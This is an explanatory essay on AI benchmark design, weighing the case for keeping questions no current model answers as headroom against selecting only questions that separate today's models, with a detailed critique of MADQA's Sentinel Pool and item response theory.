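# Reserving unsolved questions as headroom in AI benchmarks

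## Saturation, headroom and question difficulty

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. As models improve, the best ones eventually answer nearly all the questions correctly, and researchers can no longer tell from the scores which model is better or how much the latest release has improved. Some designers try to delay this by deliberately keeping questions that no current models, or almost none, answer correctly. These questions are the benchmark's reserve. The rest, which some current models answer correctly and others do not, are its active questions.

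A reserve of unsolved questions barely affects today's rankings, because every model scores at or near zero on it. Deciding whether to keep it anyway requires a few ideas about measurement, most of which predate AI benchmarks and come from the design of school and university exams. A small invented example can introduce them.

### Pass rate and discrimination

Suppose five models, A to E, take a test of six questions. A 1 marks a correct answer and a 0 a wrong one.

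| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Model D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Model E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pass rate | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% | |
| Discrimination | undefined | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.51 | undefined | |

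The pass rate of a question is the share of models that answer it correctly, or the share of attempts that are correct if each model tries several times. Exam designers often call this number "difficulty", as does *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026). The term is confusing because easier questions have a higher "difficulty". A pass rate depends on which models are tested. For example, Q6 has a pass rate of zero among these five models, but a sixth might answer it correctly.

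Discrimination measures how strongly success on one question goes with success on the rest of the test. For Q4, it is the ordinary correlation between the five models' results on Q4 (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and their scores on the other five questions (4, 3, 3, 2, 1), which is 0.72. The second set of scores excludes Q4 because the question would otherwise partly correlate with itself. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), which introduced the document-search benchmark MADQA, makes the same correction.

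Discrimination varies widely among real questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* covers 66 models on 567 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. One question had a discrimination of 0.84. Others were near zero or negative, and on those, some models that did well on the rest of the exam did worse than weaker models. A negative value is a reason to check for ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key.

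For Q6 the calculation breaks down. The correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(s − s̄) / √[ Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(s − s̄)² ]

where x is a model's result on the question, s is its score on the rest of the test, and the barred letters are averages over the models. Every model fails Q6, so every x is 0, the average is 0, and every difference x − x̄ is 0. The formula comes to zero divided by zero. Testing more models does not help for as long as they all fail. Q1 has the same problem from the other side, and it turns up in practice: all the models in *EduArt* (2026), a benchmark of art-history knowledge, answered 40 of its 871 questions correctly, which left 831 with a discrimination anyone could compute.

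Some analysts enter a 0 in these cases, which can be misleading. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) compared discrimination among weaker models with discrimination among stronger ones. Some questions that the weaker models always missed, and which therefore had a 0, were informative among the stronger models. Other questions separated the weaker models, but the stronger models always got them right. A 0 of this kind therefore depends on the group of models tested and may be temporary. A method that keeps only the questions with the highest discrimination will discard both Q1 and Q6, although Q1 is used up and Q6 may become informative later.

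### Ceiling, floor and headroom

The ceiling of a test is the highest score it can register, and the floor is the lowest. Near either one, scores stop reflecting real differences between models. A test with only Q1 would put all five models at the ceiling, and one with only Q6 would put them all at the floor. In both cases A and E would look equally good, although they clearly differ in ability.

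A benchmark can be much less informative for one model than for another. *SimGuide* (2026) compared several ways of giving an AI agent information about a user's preferences before it plans. The paper's benchmark distinguished between them in all five comparisons with Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest of the three models, but in only three with GPT-4o and two with Claude Sonnet 4.5, where many scores were already perfect.

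Headroom is the distance between the best current score and the highest score the benchmark allows. In the invented test, A scores five out of six, or 83%, so the headroom is 17 percentage points, all of it from Q6. Deleting Q6 would leave the order of the five models unchanged, but it would raise A's score to 100% and eliminate the headroom. A new model, F, that could answer all six questions would beat A by six to five on the full test but only tie with A on the shortened one.

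This example shows the argument for reserving unsolved questions, and also its weakness. If the answer key for Q6 is wrong, F will fail the question like the others, and the 17 points of apparent headroom don't exist.

The usual check on a shortened benchmark would not have caught the loss. Running a full benchmark can be expensive, so researchers often practise subset selection, in which they choose a small part of the benchmark that should rank or score the models as the whole would. To check that the subset preserves the ranking, they compute a rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings of the same models agree. A value of 1 means identical order, and 0 means no relation. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports two versions. Spearman's ρ is the ordinary correlation applied to the models' ranks instead of their scores. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs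 of models that the two orderings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.80 means that the orderings agree on 90% of pairs.

Deleting Q6 gives a rank correlation of exactly 1 on either version, because a question that every model fails cannot change the ranking.

An even smaller set, with only the two most discriminating questions (Q3 and Q4), gives the five models scores of 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0. This ordering still correlates strongly with the original (Spearman's ρ = 0.95, Kendall's τ = 0.89). But A and B, the two best models, are now tied, and most leaderboard readers probably care most about how those two compare. Rank correlation averages over all the models, so it can stay high even when the scores no longer separate the best ones.

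### Saturation and stagnation

"Saturated" usually means roughly that the top scores on a benchmark are clustered near the maximum. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, uses a stricter definition, under which the top models must be statistically indistinguishable and their scores must be approaching the benchmark's ceiling. When the top models are tied but their scores are well below the ceiling, the study calls this stagnation. A stagnated benchmark may start separating models again once developers find better ways to build them, whereas a saturated one has little room left for scores to differ.

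They also propose an index, running from 0 to 1, for how tightly the top models are bunched. It compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best score with the error one would expect in that gap from a test of limited size. Write s₁ and s₅ for the two scores as fractions and n for the number of questions. Then

SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

If the gap between the best and fifth-best scores is small compared with the standard error, R is near 0 and the index S is near 1. On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model in Akhtar and colleagues' data scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. With 500 problems, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points, so the one-point gap gives an R of 0.30 and an S of 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues label any S of 0.9 or above "very high".

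The standard error in the index divides by √n, whereas the textbook formula divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root so that a few very large benchmarks would not get tiny errors and misleadingly low indices. With n in the formula, the standard error for Math-500 falls to 0.7 points, R rises to 1.40 and the index drops to 0.14, which they would label "low". The top five would still count as tied at the usual 95% level, so the conclusion about Math-500 still holds. In their sensitivity check, only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept the same label after this switch, but the order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated hardly changed (a Spearman correlation of 0.92). The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for judging any one of them.

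The index also cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation. Its formula measures how closely scores bunch together and does not account for their distance from 100%. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score achieved so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the leading model is at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench, whose makers regularly refresh its questions, has an index of 0.99, higher than Math-500's, even though its top models score about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as stagnation, which required looking at the scores as well as the index.

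Ties far below the maximum score are not rare. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI agents on fixing bugs in real software. The top ten agents scored within 3.6 percentage points of one another, and none of the 45 pairs differed significantly. Between them, the ten solved 91% of the tasks, well above any single agent's score, so they were failing on partly different tasks.

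A reserve does not prevent ties either. Suppose all five models in the invented test improve until each answers Q1 to Q5 correctly and scores 83%. If Q6 has a correct answer that some future model can find, the test has stagnated and the tie will eventually break. If the answer key for Q6 is wrong, 83% was always the true ceiling and the test is saturated. The scores are the same in both cases, so someone has to examine Q6 to tell them apart.

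### Held out from whom, and unsolved by whom

Writers on benchmarks use "held out" in two largely unrelated senses. In the first, a designer keeps questions in the test for future models because current models fail them. These questions form a reserve and can be entirely public. In the second, a designer keeps questions or their answers secret from developers so that nobody can train a model on them, and these questions can be easy.

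FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is an example of secrecy. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and has access to them and their solutions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes one exception, a set of 50 for which OpenAI receives the problem statements but not the solutions. MADQA combines secrecy with headroom. It reserves a fifth of its test set, called the Sentinel Pool, for questions that current models fail, and keeps the whole test set, including the easy questions, on a hidden server. Secrecy guards against inflated scores but creates no headroom, because a model that can solve a question without having seen it before will do so whether or not the question was secret.

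The term "unsolved" also needs care, because most reserves consist of questions that models fail but people can answer. Human annotators wrote MADQA's questions and recorded the answers, so when every model fails one, somebody can check the recorded answer against the documents. Other benchmarks consist of problems that nobody has solved. The Open Problems collection in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* has no answer key, and a purpose-built program checks each proposed solution. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom picked 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that were still open in August 2026. To score, an AI system must prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. Five systems each had a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero.

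First Proof falls between these. Contributors to the project supplied problems from their own research that they had solved but not yet published, so the problems are new to the models and known to be solvable. Open problems may not be solvable. Adamczewski and Bloom cite an estimate from the Open Problems team that 10–40% of the problems in its collection may have no solution of the required form, which would put the highest possible score somewhere between 60% and 90%. If so, measuring headroom up to 100% overstates it by an amount that is not yet known.

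### The dispute

Researchers take three broad positions on what to do with questions that no model answers. The designers of MADQA reserve them so that future models have something left to solve. Ndzomga would leave them out of routine testing of AI agents and run only tasks with past pass rates between 30% and 70%, because these best show which agent is better now and running every task is costly. Others would change the scoring or the questions. Dong and colleagues want to replace pass/fail marks with graded credit, for instance for how fast a program runs, so that two models that both pass can still get different scores. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes making existing multiple-choice questions harder by pooling the answer options of several questions into one long list. The more common response, according to *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026),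 is to build a harder benchmark or keep updating the old one. The disagreement is partly about whether a benchmark should rank current models cheaply or stay useful for years. Much of the rest is about facts: how many unsolved questions are hard and how many are faulty, how many months pass before a new model answers them, and how picking questions because models failed them affects scores.

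## The case for reserving questions no model answers

MADQA introduced a reserve of questions described as unsolved, the Sentinel Pool, in March 2026, and published enough detail for outsiders to check how well it worked. That check supports the idea of a reserve more than MADQA's execution of it. Once the scoring improved, current models could answer more than half of the questions in the pool.

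### How MADQA fills its Sentinel Pool

A system taking MADQA gets a question and a collection of 800 PDF files, about 18,600 pages, and must find the answer and cite the pages it came from. The files include tax filings, annual reports, restaurant menus and toxicology reports. One question asks for the total excess permit revenue in Minnesota from 2014 to 2019. No single file covers those years, so the system has to find two reports and add up figures from both. Another asks which state scored highest for policies and programmes in a 2015 ranking of bicycle-friendly states. The ranking shows those scores only as shades of blue, so a text search cannot find the answer.

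There are 2,250 of these questions, and running all of them on every new model would be expensive. One of the costlier agents, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, ran up a bill of about $850 on the 500-question test set alone. The designers therefore set aside 500 questions for testing and 200 for development, and left the other 1,550 for training. According to *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, they chose the test questions in four steps:

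1. Sixteen models from five companies attempted every question.
2. The designers computed each question's pass rate and its discrimination.
3. Questions with a pass rate of 10% or less filled the Sentinel Pool, which takes up 100 of the 500 places, whatever their discrimination.
4. The designers sorted the other questions into nine bins by pass rate, from 10–20% up to 90–100%, and filled the remaining 400 places with the most discriminating questions in each bin.

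The bins keep the test spread across easy and hard questions. Without the bins and the pool, selecting for discrimination alone would favor a question that only the two weakest models miss over one that only the best model answers correctly. The sixteen models' overall scores ran from 0.30 to 0.69 out of 1, with two models well behind the rest. With those scores, the correlation formula gives a discrimination of about 0.85 for a question that all but those two models answer correctly. A question that only the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, answers correctly gets about 0.32, the highest possible for a question that only one model solves.

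Headroom can also come from choosing whole benchmarks that are still hard. Mai and Attia (2025) built *HELM Long Context*, a Stanford leaderboard for models that read very long inputs, and included many benchmarks that recent models had not yet saturated. The leaderboard will need new benchmarks once models saturate these. MADQA was instead designed to have headroom within a single test.

### The rank correlation with the full benchmark

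The designers report a Spearman correlation above 0.85 between the ranking on the 500 test questions and the ranking on all 2,250. They name no other models for this check, so they almost certainly used the same sixteen whose answers had guided the selection. The designers chose the active questions because results on them agreed with those models' total scores, so a ranking based on them is bound to agree with the total to some extent, which inflates the correlation. The test questions also make up 22% of the full set, so the correlation partly compares the test with itself. A stricter check would choose the questions using some of the models and compare the rankings of the others.

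Nor is 0.85 especially high. For sixteen models without ties, Spearman's formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / 4080

where d is the number of places a model moves between the two rankings. A ρ of 0.85 corresponds to a Σd² of 102, which is what one would get if every model moved by about two and a half places. Some of that shuffling is harmless, since the models in fifth to eighth place on the full set were within about one percentage point of one another.

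None of this is evidence for or against the reserve. Models that all score near zero on the pool rank in much the same order with or without it, as the five invented models did with Q6. The 0.85 therefore reflects the 400 active questions.

### "Unsolved" questions that models could solve

In the main text, the designers describe the pool as questions that no current model can solve, with a baseline accuracy of 0%. The rule in their appendix is looser. Its 10% limit admits questions that one of the sixteen models solved (6.25%), but not two (12.5%). The designers do not report how many of the 100 questions had one solver. This matters most for the strongest models, because a lone solver is more likely to be Gemini 3 Pro than GPT-4.1 Nano. In the extreme case, if Gemini 3 Pro had been the lone solver of every pool question, it would have scored 100% on the "unsolved" questions. Borchmann,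 Van Landeghem and colleagues (2026), in *How Agents and Humans Reason Over Document Collections*, still gave the figure as 0% when they presented the benchmark at ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

The scoring probably did more damage than the threshold. The designers made the selection with ANLS*, a string-matching score that gives more credit when fewer character edits would turn a model's answer into the recorded one. They later dropped it as too strict. Human reviewers judged 35% of the predictions that ANLS* had scored as zero to be correct, even though the designers had already added alternative answers to the key. For example, if the recorded answer is "2,400 cwt" and a model writes "2,400 hundredweight", the answer is right but the strings are very different. *VELD-QA* (2026), another benchmark of questions about long documents, avoids exact string matching for the same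 reason and uses a language model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

MADQA's final scoring is similar. An answer that exactly matches the key counts as correct, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives every other answer full, half or no credit. Its scores agree closely with those of human markers. But the designers had already used ANLS* to pick the test questions, and they do not mention picking them again.

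On an ordinary question, a false zero slightly lowers one model's score. The reserved pool is selected for zeros, so it tends to collect questions whose correct answers a string comparison fails to recognise. If each zero had a 35% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a question with sixteen zeros would have five or six correct answers marked wrong on average, and only about one such question in a thousand would have none. Real errors are surely not independent, and a question that is hard for every model will have fewer of them. Even so, 35% is a worrying error rate for a filter meant to find questions that every model fails.

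The designers' later analysis gives a firmer figure. Under the final scoring, only 42 test questions (8.4%) were solved by fewer than 10% of the AI systems. Even if all 42 are in the pool, at least 58 other pool questions were each solved by two or more systems. The set of systems had changed somewhat by then, and models' answers vary between runs, so the new scoring may not explain all 58. Whatever the causes, most of the pool was not a reserve in the sense the designers intended.

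### How much of the 80% plateau comes from the design

Gemini 3 Pro, working as an agent with a keyword search tool, scored 82.2% on MADQA, the best AI result and the same score as people using that tool. When the designers gave people the right pages, their score rose to 99.4%, so nearly all the questions, including most of the Sentinel Pool, have answers that a person can find. The designers attribute the gap to searching and put the search tool's theoretical ceiling at roughly 80%. *Accuracy at What Cost?* (2026), a blog post from Snowflake, the company behind the project, describes "a nearly 20% gap that neither humans nor LLMs can close", but it does not mention the Sentinel Pool.

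Anyone who knows about the pool should be suspicious of that gap, because 100 questions stuck at zero would cap every raw score at 80%. The published scores also include a correction for the judge's mistakes:

corrected score = (raw score + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The designers measured these at 0.98 and 1.00 on a sample of 200 answers, so the correction divides the raw score by 0.98, and 80% becomes 81.6%. If the score on the pool were really 0%, a system that answered all 400 active questions would score 81.6%, and the plateau would come entirely from the design.

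Gemini 3 Pro scored 82.2%, slightly above that cap, so it must have got some credit in the pool. A question-by-question comparison with the human searchers, counting half-credit answers as correct, shows that it got more than a little. The people failed 86 questions, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 53 of those. It failed the other 33, plus 54 that the people answered, for a total of 87. Only 400 of the test questions lie outside the pool, so any correct answers beyond 400 must come from inside it.

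| Who answered correctly, under the final scoring | Questions out of 500 | Pool questions among them, at minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro with the search tool | 413 | 13 |
| People with the same search tool | 414 | 14 |
| At least two of the AI systems | 458 | 58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, the people, or both | 467 | 67 |

A block of unsolvable questions therefore cannot explain the plateau. If it did, the people and Gemini 3 Pro would have failed nearly the same questions. They shared 33 failures, about twice the 15 expected if their failures were unrelated, but far fewer than 86. The table is equally strong evidence against a search-tool ceiling near 80%, since the people and Gemini 3 Pro answered 93% of the questions between them with that tool. They largely failed different questions and happened to fail about the same number.

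The design still lowers scores, because the pool raises the share of difficult questions in the test. The size of the effect on Gemini 3 Pro depends on how many of the 100 pool questions it answered correctly, which the designers do not report. If it answered 13, it also answered every active question, and the pool lowers its score by 17 points. If it answered 50, it scored 91% on the active questions, and the pool lowers its score by 8 points. If it answered 83, the pool has no effect on its score. The middle case is a guess, but it seems the most plausible given how many pool questions had several solvers. In that case, the design would account for a little under half of the gap between Gemini 3 Pro's score and 100%.

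Outsiders cannot easily replace the guess with a number. The test answers are secret, and Reasoning with Machines Lab's *MADQA Dataset* lists each question's subject area and document type, among other details, but not whether it belongs to the pool. Navarro (2026), in *How Progress Agentic RAG Reached #1 on the Snowflake MADQA Leaderboard*, announced in August that a product of the software company Progress had taken first place, but gave no score, either overall or for the pool.

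MADQA's designers could fix this by reporting separate scores for the pool and the active questions, which wouldn't give away any answers. Google DeepMind did something similar in a benchmark of office work with complicated visual files, which Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) introduced in November. Each task has about 70 marking criteria on average. Some are baseline checks that models should pass, and the others, called "Climb" criteria, are harder and meant to separate strong models. The headline score counts only the Climb criteria, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 57%. The Climb criteria are not a reserve, since the best models already meet more than half of them.

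### One scale for several generations of models

The faults in MADQA's pool come from how the designers selected and marked the questions, and another team could avoid those faults. The arguments for having a reserve at all don't depend on MADQA.

One is continuity. Take an invented benchmark with 400 active questions and 100 reserved ones, and four successive generations of models:

| | Active questions | Reserve | Full test |
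|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | 90% | 0% | 72.0% |
| Generation 2 | 98% | 5% | 79.4% |
| Generation 3 | 99.5% | 30% | 85.6% |
| Generation 4 | 99.5% | 60% | 91.6% |

Each generation scores at least six points higher than the one before on the full test, and anyone can compare the fourth generation with the first. The last two generations score the same on the active questions alone, so a benchmark limited to those questions could no longer measure progress.

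People who want to know whether progress is speeding up need this kind of series. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its index of language-model capability for roughly a year after March 2023, and that no later model has led for a third as long. OpenAI's o1 came closest, with a little over three months. That comparison is possible only because the index puts models from 2023 and 2026 on one scale. Combining scores from different tests requires assumptions about how those scores relate, and a single test that stayed informative for several years would need fewer such assumptions.

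Scores on a replacement test can't be compared directly with scores on the original. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists fourteen "legacy" evaluations, including Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench 2.1, next to current ones such as HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench 4.0. If an old model scored 40% on the old version of a test and a new model scores 40% on a harder new version, the new model is presumably better, but nobody can tell by how much without running both models on the same version. That becomes difficult once a developer withdraws the old model.

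A reserve lets a benchmark keep producing comparable scores only if the rest of the test stays the same, which may not hold for MADQA. MADQA plans to refresh its hidden test set periodically, which helps against leaks but changes the questions. It also promises version numbers for the data and the scoring, so people will at least know which results they can compare.

The change from ANLS* to the language-model judge shows why such labels matter. Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking scored 0.60 to GPT-5 Mini's 0.55 under ANLS* on all 2,250 questions, but 60% to GPT-5 Mini's 67% on the test set with the new judge. Both the questions and the marking changed, so these results do not show which change caused the reversal.

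The files could also change, because Reasoning with Machines Lab does not host the PDFs, which other organisations uploaded to a public document site. If an uploader removes one, the questions about it become impossible for anyone who has not kept a copy. Those questions would look just like hard questions that no model has solved yet.

### Early notice of a jump in ability

A reserve can also reveal a new ability that the total score does not show. Suppose a laboratory's new model answers 10 pool questions that the previous model failed. On the active questions it gains 30 and loses 30, which would be ordinary variation between two models of similar strength. On a test of 500 questions, its total rises by 2 points. The standard error of a score near 82% is 1.7 points, so hardly anyone would investigate the rise. Comparing the 40 gains with the 30 losses across the whole test helps little,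 because two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time.

Inside the pool, the new model has ten gains and no losses. Two equally good models would produce a split that uneven only about once in 500 comparisons. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, because the questions were chosen from the old model's failures. That made losses impossible, and the old model might answer a few of the questions on a second try. The laboratory should therefore compare the new model with a fresh run of the old one. If the old model still gets none or almost none of the ten, the models really do differ.

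Luck probably doesn't explain successes of this kind. MADQA's answers are mostly specific names, numbers and dates. When the designers asked six models to guess the test answers without seeing any documents, the models got 9% to 15% right. Only about 3 percentage points of that came from chance on yes/no and two-option questions, and the designers attribute the rest to what the models remembered from training. A model is unlikely to guess the answer to a question that fifteen or sixteen models failed even when they could search the documents.

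The type of question can also help explain what changed, because difficulty on MADQA varies widely by type. On questions that need evidence from two or more pages of the same document, five of the stronger models averaged 72% when the pages were very similar in content and 35% when they were very different. If a new model answered a batch of reserved questions whose pages were very different, its developers would have a good idea of where to look for the cause. The total score alone would not distinguish this from a small improvement on every type of question.

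Getting this early notice means paying to run questions that most models will fail. In MADQA the pool is a fifth of the test, and it may well take more than a fifth of the budget, since the designers found that agents often keep searching on questions they end up getting wrong. With the final scoring, only 5 of the 500 test questions were easier for weak models than for strong ones. A weak model is therefore unlikely to do unexpectedly well on the pool, so an evaluator could save money by running those 100 questions only on models that do well on the other 400.

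### Ruling out a dangerous capability

Safety evaluators often care less about comparing models than about whether a model can do a specific dangerous task, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network without human help. A test can support the conclusion that it can't if the test is easier than the dangerous task, so that any model capable of the task would also pass the test. A model that fails then can't do the task, though a model that passes may not be able to do it either.

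Once every new model passes, the test can no longer rule out that a model is dangerous. Passing does not show that a model is dangerous either, because the test is easier than the real task. The evaluator must then either gather evidence that is slower and more expensive to collect, such as trials in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help, or assume the model is dangerous and apply strict safeguards. Saturation is therefore more serious here than on a leaderboard, where it only leaves several models tied, because a developer may have to decide on a release without knowing whether the model has reached a dangerous level of capability. Including questions that current models fail delays this problem until new models can answer them.

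The number of questions matters. If a new model fails all 100 questions in a reserve, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate on questions of that kind is below 3%. The general bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

for n questions, which gives 14% for a reserve of 20. The bound is useful only for new models, because the models whose failures defined the reserve score zero by selection. And 3% may still be too high. Someone who can retry, and can tell when an attempt has worked, would succeed at least once in 50 independent attempts 78% of the time.

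The safety argument requires questions that are somewhat easier than the dangerous task but that today's models still fail. If the questions are harder than the task, a model can fail every one of them and still be dangerous. MADQA's rule would not find the right questions, because it is based only on how many models failed. Someone who understands the danger has to judge how difficult each question is compared with the dangerous task.

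Marking errors are also worse in safety tests, because a wrong answer key makes a capable model look harmless. On a leaderboard, it usually just lowers all the good models' scores by the same amount. MADQA concerns ordinary office documents, but its pool shows the kind of error that would be dangerous in a safety test. Under ANLS*, each of the pool's 100 questions appeared to have been answered by at most one of sixteen models. Under better marking, at least 58 of them had been answered by two or more. If those questions had been about making a weapon, the original zeros would have given false reassurance.

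Evaluators can get the same false reassurance by putting in too little effort. Gemini 3 Pro answered only about 12% of MADQA's questions correctly with a single search, but it matched the human searchers after about nine searches. An evaluator who stopped after the first search would have concluded that the model could barely find anything in a collection of documents. A low score can rule out a danger only if the model had at least the tools, time and number of attempts that a determined user would give it, which makes a reserve much more expensive to run for safety purposes than for a leaderboard.

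## The case for choosing only questions that separate current models

Every reserved question takes up a place in the test and costs money to run on models that will probably fail it. Most researchers who shorten benchmarks prefer to use that place for a question that some current models answer correctly and others don't. They have a theoretical reason for this, and in experiments such questions have ranked current models well. The main weakness of both the theory and the experiments is that they concern only the models whose answers guided the selection, or similar models.

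### Why a 50% pass rate is the most informative

The theoretical reason comes from item response theory, which exam designers developed to estimate people's ability from their right and wrong answers. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, each AI model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty b on the same scale, and the probability of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. (Unlike the pass rate, b is higher for harder questions.)

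The usual measure of how much an answer reveals about θ is Fisher information. Write x = 1 for a correct answer and x = 0 for a wrong one. The logarithm of the probability of the observed answer is

x ln p + (1 − x) ln(1 − p)

and its slope with respect to θ measures how strongly the answer pushes the ability estimate up or down. In the Rasch model dp/dθ = p(1 − p), which simplifies the slope to x − p. Fisher information is the average of the squared slope. A correct answer has probability p and slope 1 − p, and a wrong answer has probability 1 − p and slope −p, so

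I = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If p is a model's chance of answering a question correctly, p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, 0.09 at 10% and zero at 0%. It is low near 0% because when a model was almost certain to fail, its failure barely changes the estimate of its ability. A success would change the estimate a lot, but successes are too rare to raise the average change much.

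Information adds up over independent questions, and the standard error of a model's estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred questions that the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly give a standard error of 0.2. Matching that takes 278 questions if the chance is 10%, and no number of questions is enough if the chance is 0%.

In this formula, p is one model's chance of success. As *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) explains, a question is most informative about models whose ability is near its difficulty. Selecting questions by their pass rate across many models substitutes the group's average for p, which works well for models in the middle of the group but less well for the best ones. Suppose a typical model has an ability of 0 and the best has an ability of 2. A question of difficulty 0, which the typical model answers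 correctly half the time, gives 0.105 units of information about the best model. A question of difficulty 2, which the typical model answers correctly only 12% of the time, gives 0.25. Anyone who mainly wants to compare the leading models should therefore prefer questions that most models fail, but the formula gives no reason to include questions that the leading models fail too.

### Why an unsolved question has no estimated difficulty

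The formula requires a difficulty for each question, which analysts estimate from models' answers. This doesn't work for a question that every model has failed. The probability of that result is the product, over all the models, of

1 − p = 1 / (1 + e^(θ − b))

Each of these factors gets closer to 1 as the difficulty b rises. A higher difficulty therefore always fits the data better, so the best-fitting value is infinite. At infinite difficulty, p is zero for every possible model, and so is the estimated information. This includes future models that might well answer the question, although nobody has evidence about them.

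Analysts can get a finite estimate by adding a prior, an assumption made before seeing the answers about how difficulties are distributed. The estimate depends heavily on the prior. Suppose sixteen models, all with an ability of 0, fail a question. With a normal prior that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the most probable difficulty is 1.97, and a new model with an ability of 2 would have a 51% chance of answering correctly. With the same sixteen failures but a standard deviation of 3, the most probable difficulty is 3.65 and the new model's chance is 16%.

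This uncertainty affects which questions a selection method picks. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) compared two measures of how informative a question is, one computed from single best estimates and the other averaged over the uncertainty in those estimates. The first measure was near zero for a large share of questions, especially when calculated for the weakest or strongest models. For models at the 75th percentile of ability, the two measures had a rank correlation of −0.40, so questions that ranked low on one tended to rank high on the other. Selecting questions using single estimates can therefore discard some that would help to compare strong models.

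### What selection methods do with unsolved questions

The best-known methods for shortening benchmarks date from 2023 and 2024, and they treat unsolved questions differently. Anchor Points, by Vivek and colleagues, groups questions by the confidence each model assigns to the correct answer, then keeps one representative from each group. The method can distinguish two questions that every model fails if the models come close to choosing the correct answer on one but not the other.

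Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, adapted the method to benchmarks that only record whether an answer was right. They list past models' results on each question and group questions with similar lists. They then choose one question to represent each group and weight it by the group's size. Every unsolved question has the same list, all zeros, so these questions end up in one group with one representative.

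In a 500-question benchmark with a reserve of 100, the one question representing the reserve would carry at least a fifth of the total weight. A future model that could answer 30 of the 100 should gain 6 points, but it would gain 20 or more if it answered the representative question correctly and none if it didn't. Maia Polo and colleagues also offer a version that groups questions by their estimated item response parameters, but it is unlikely to help here because the estimation can't distinguish questions with identical results.

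The compression works very well on current models. Maia Polo and colleagues used 100 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions to estimate scores on the full benchmark to within about 2 percentage points. They warn that the patterns of right and wrong answers can change over time, which would make the groups of questions unreliable.

In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) looked for the most informative questions in six benchmarks, using results from more than 5,000 models on 28,632 questions. According to *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026), the first step removes questions that are too easy, that discriminate poorly, or on which models' results hardly vary. This step removes any unsolved question, because every model gets it wrong. It probably removed few unsolved questions from these benchmarks, because five of the six are multiple-choice and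 some of the 5,000 models would have guessed right. The same rule would remove far more from a benchmark with free-form answers and a few dozen test runs.

Many newer methods keep this preference for questions that separate past models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) discards questions with almost no variation, then ranks the rest by their total information across models. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, choose questions by mutual information, which measures how much a model's result on one question reduces uncertainty about its overall score. A question that every model fails has zero mutual information because its result is known in advance. Their method mostly selects questions of medium difficulty. They advise against using its subsets on models much stronger than those used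 to choose the questions, because such models may pass every question.

Some researchers choose questions without using earlier models' results. Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Scales++*, call it a "fragile assumption" that future models will fail in the same patterns as earlier ones. They had GPT-4o rate each question on 16 scales, such as how much logical reasoning it requires, and used the ratings to choose a varied subset. With 2% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, they predicted models' scores on the full test with an average error of 2.9 points. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, instead choose questions whose text resembles that of as many other questions as possible. On 35 benchmarks and 18 leading models, this method predicted scores better than twelve alternatives, including choosing the hardest questions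 and choosing those that best separate models.

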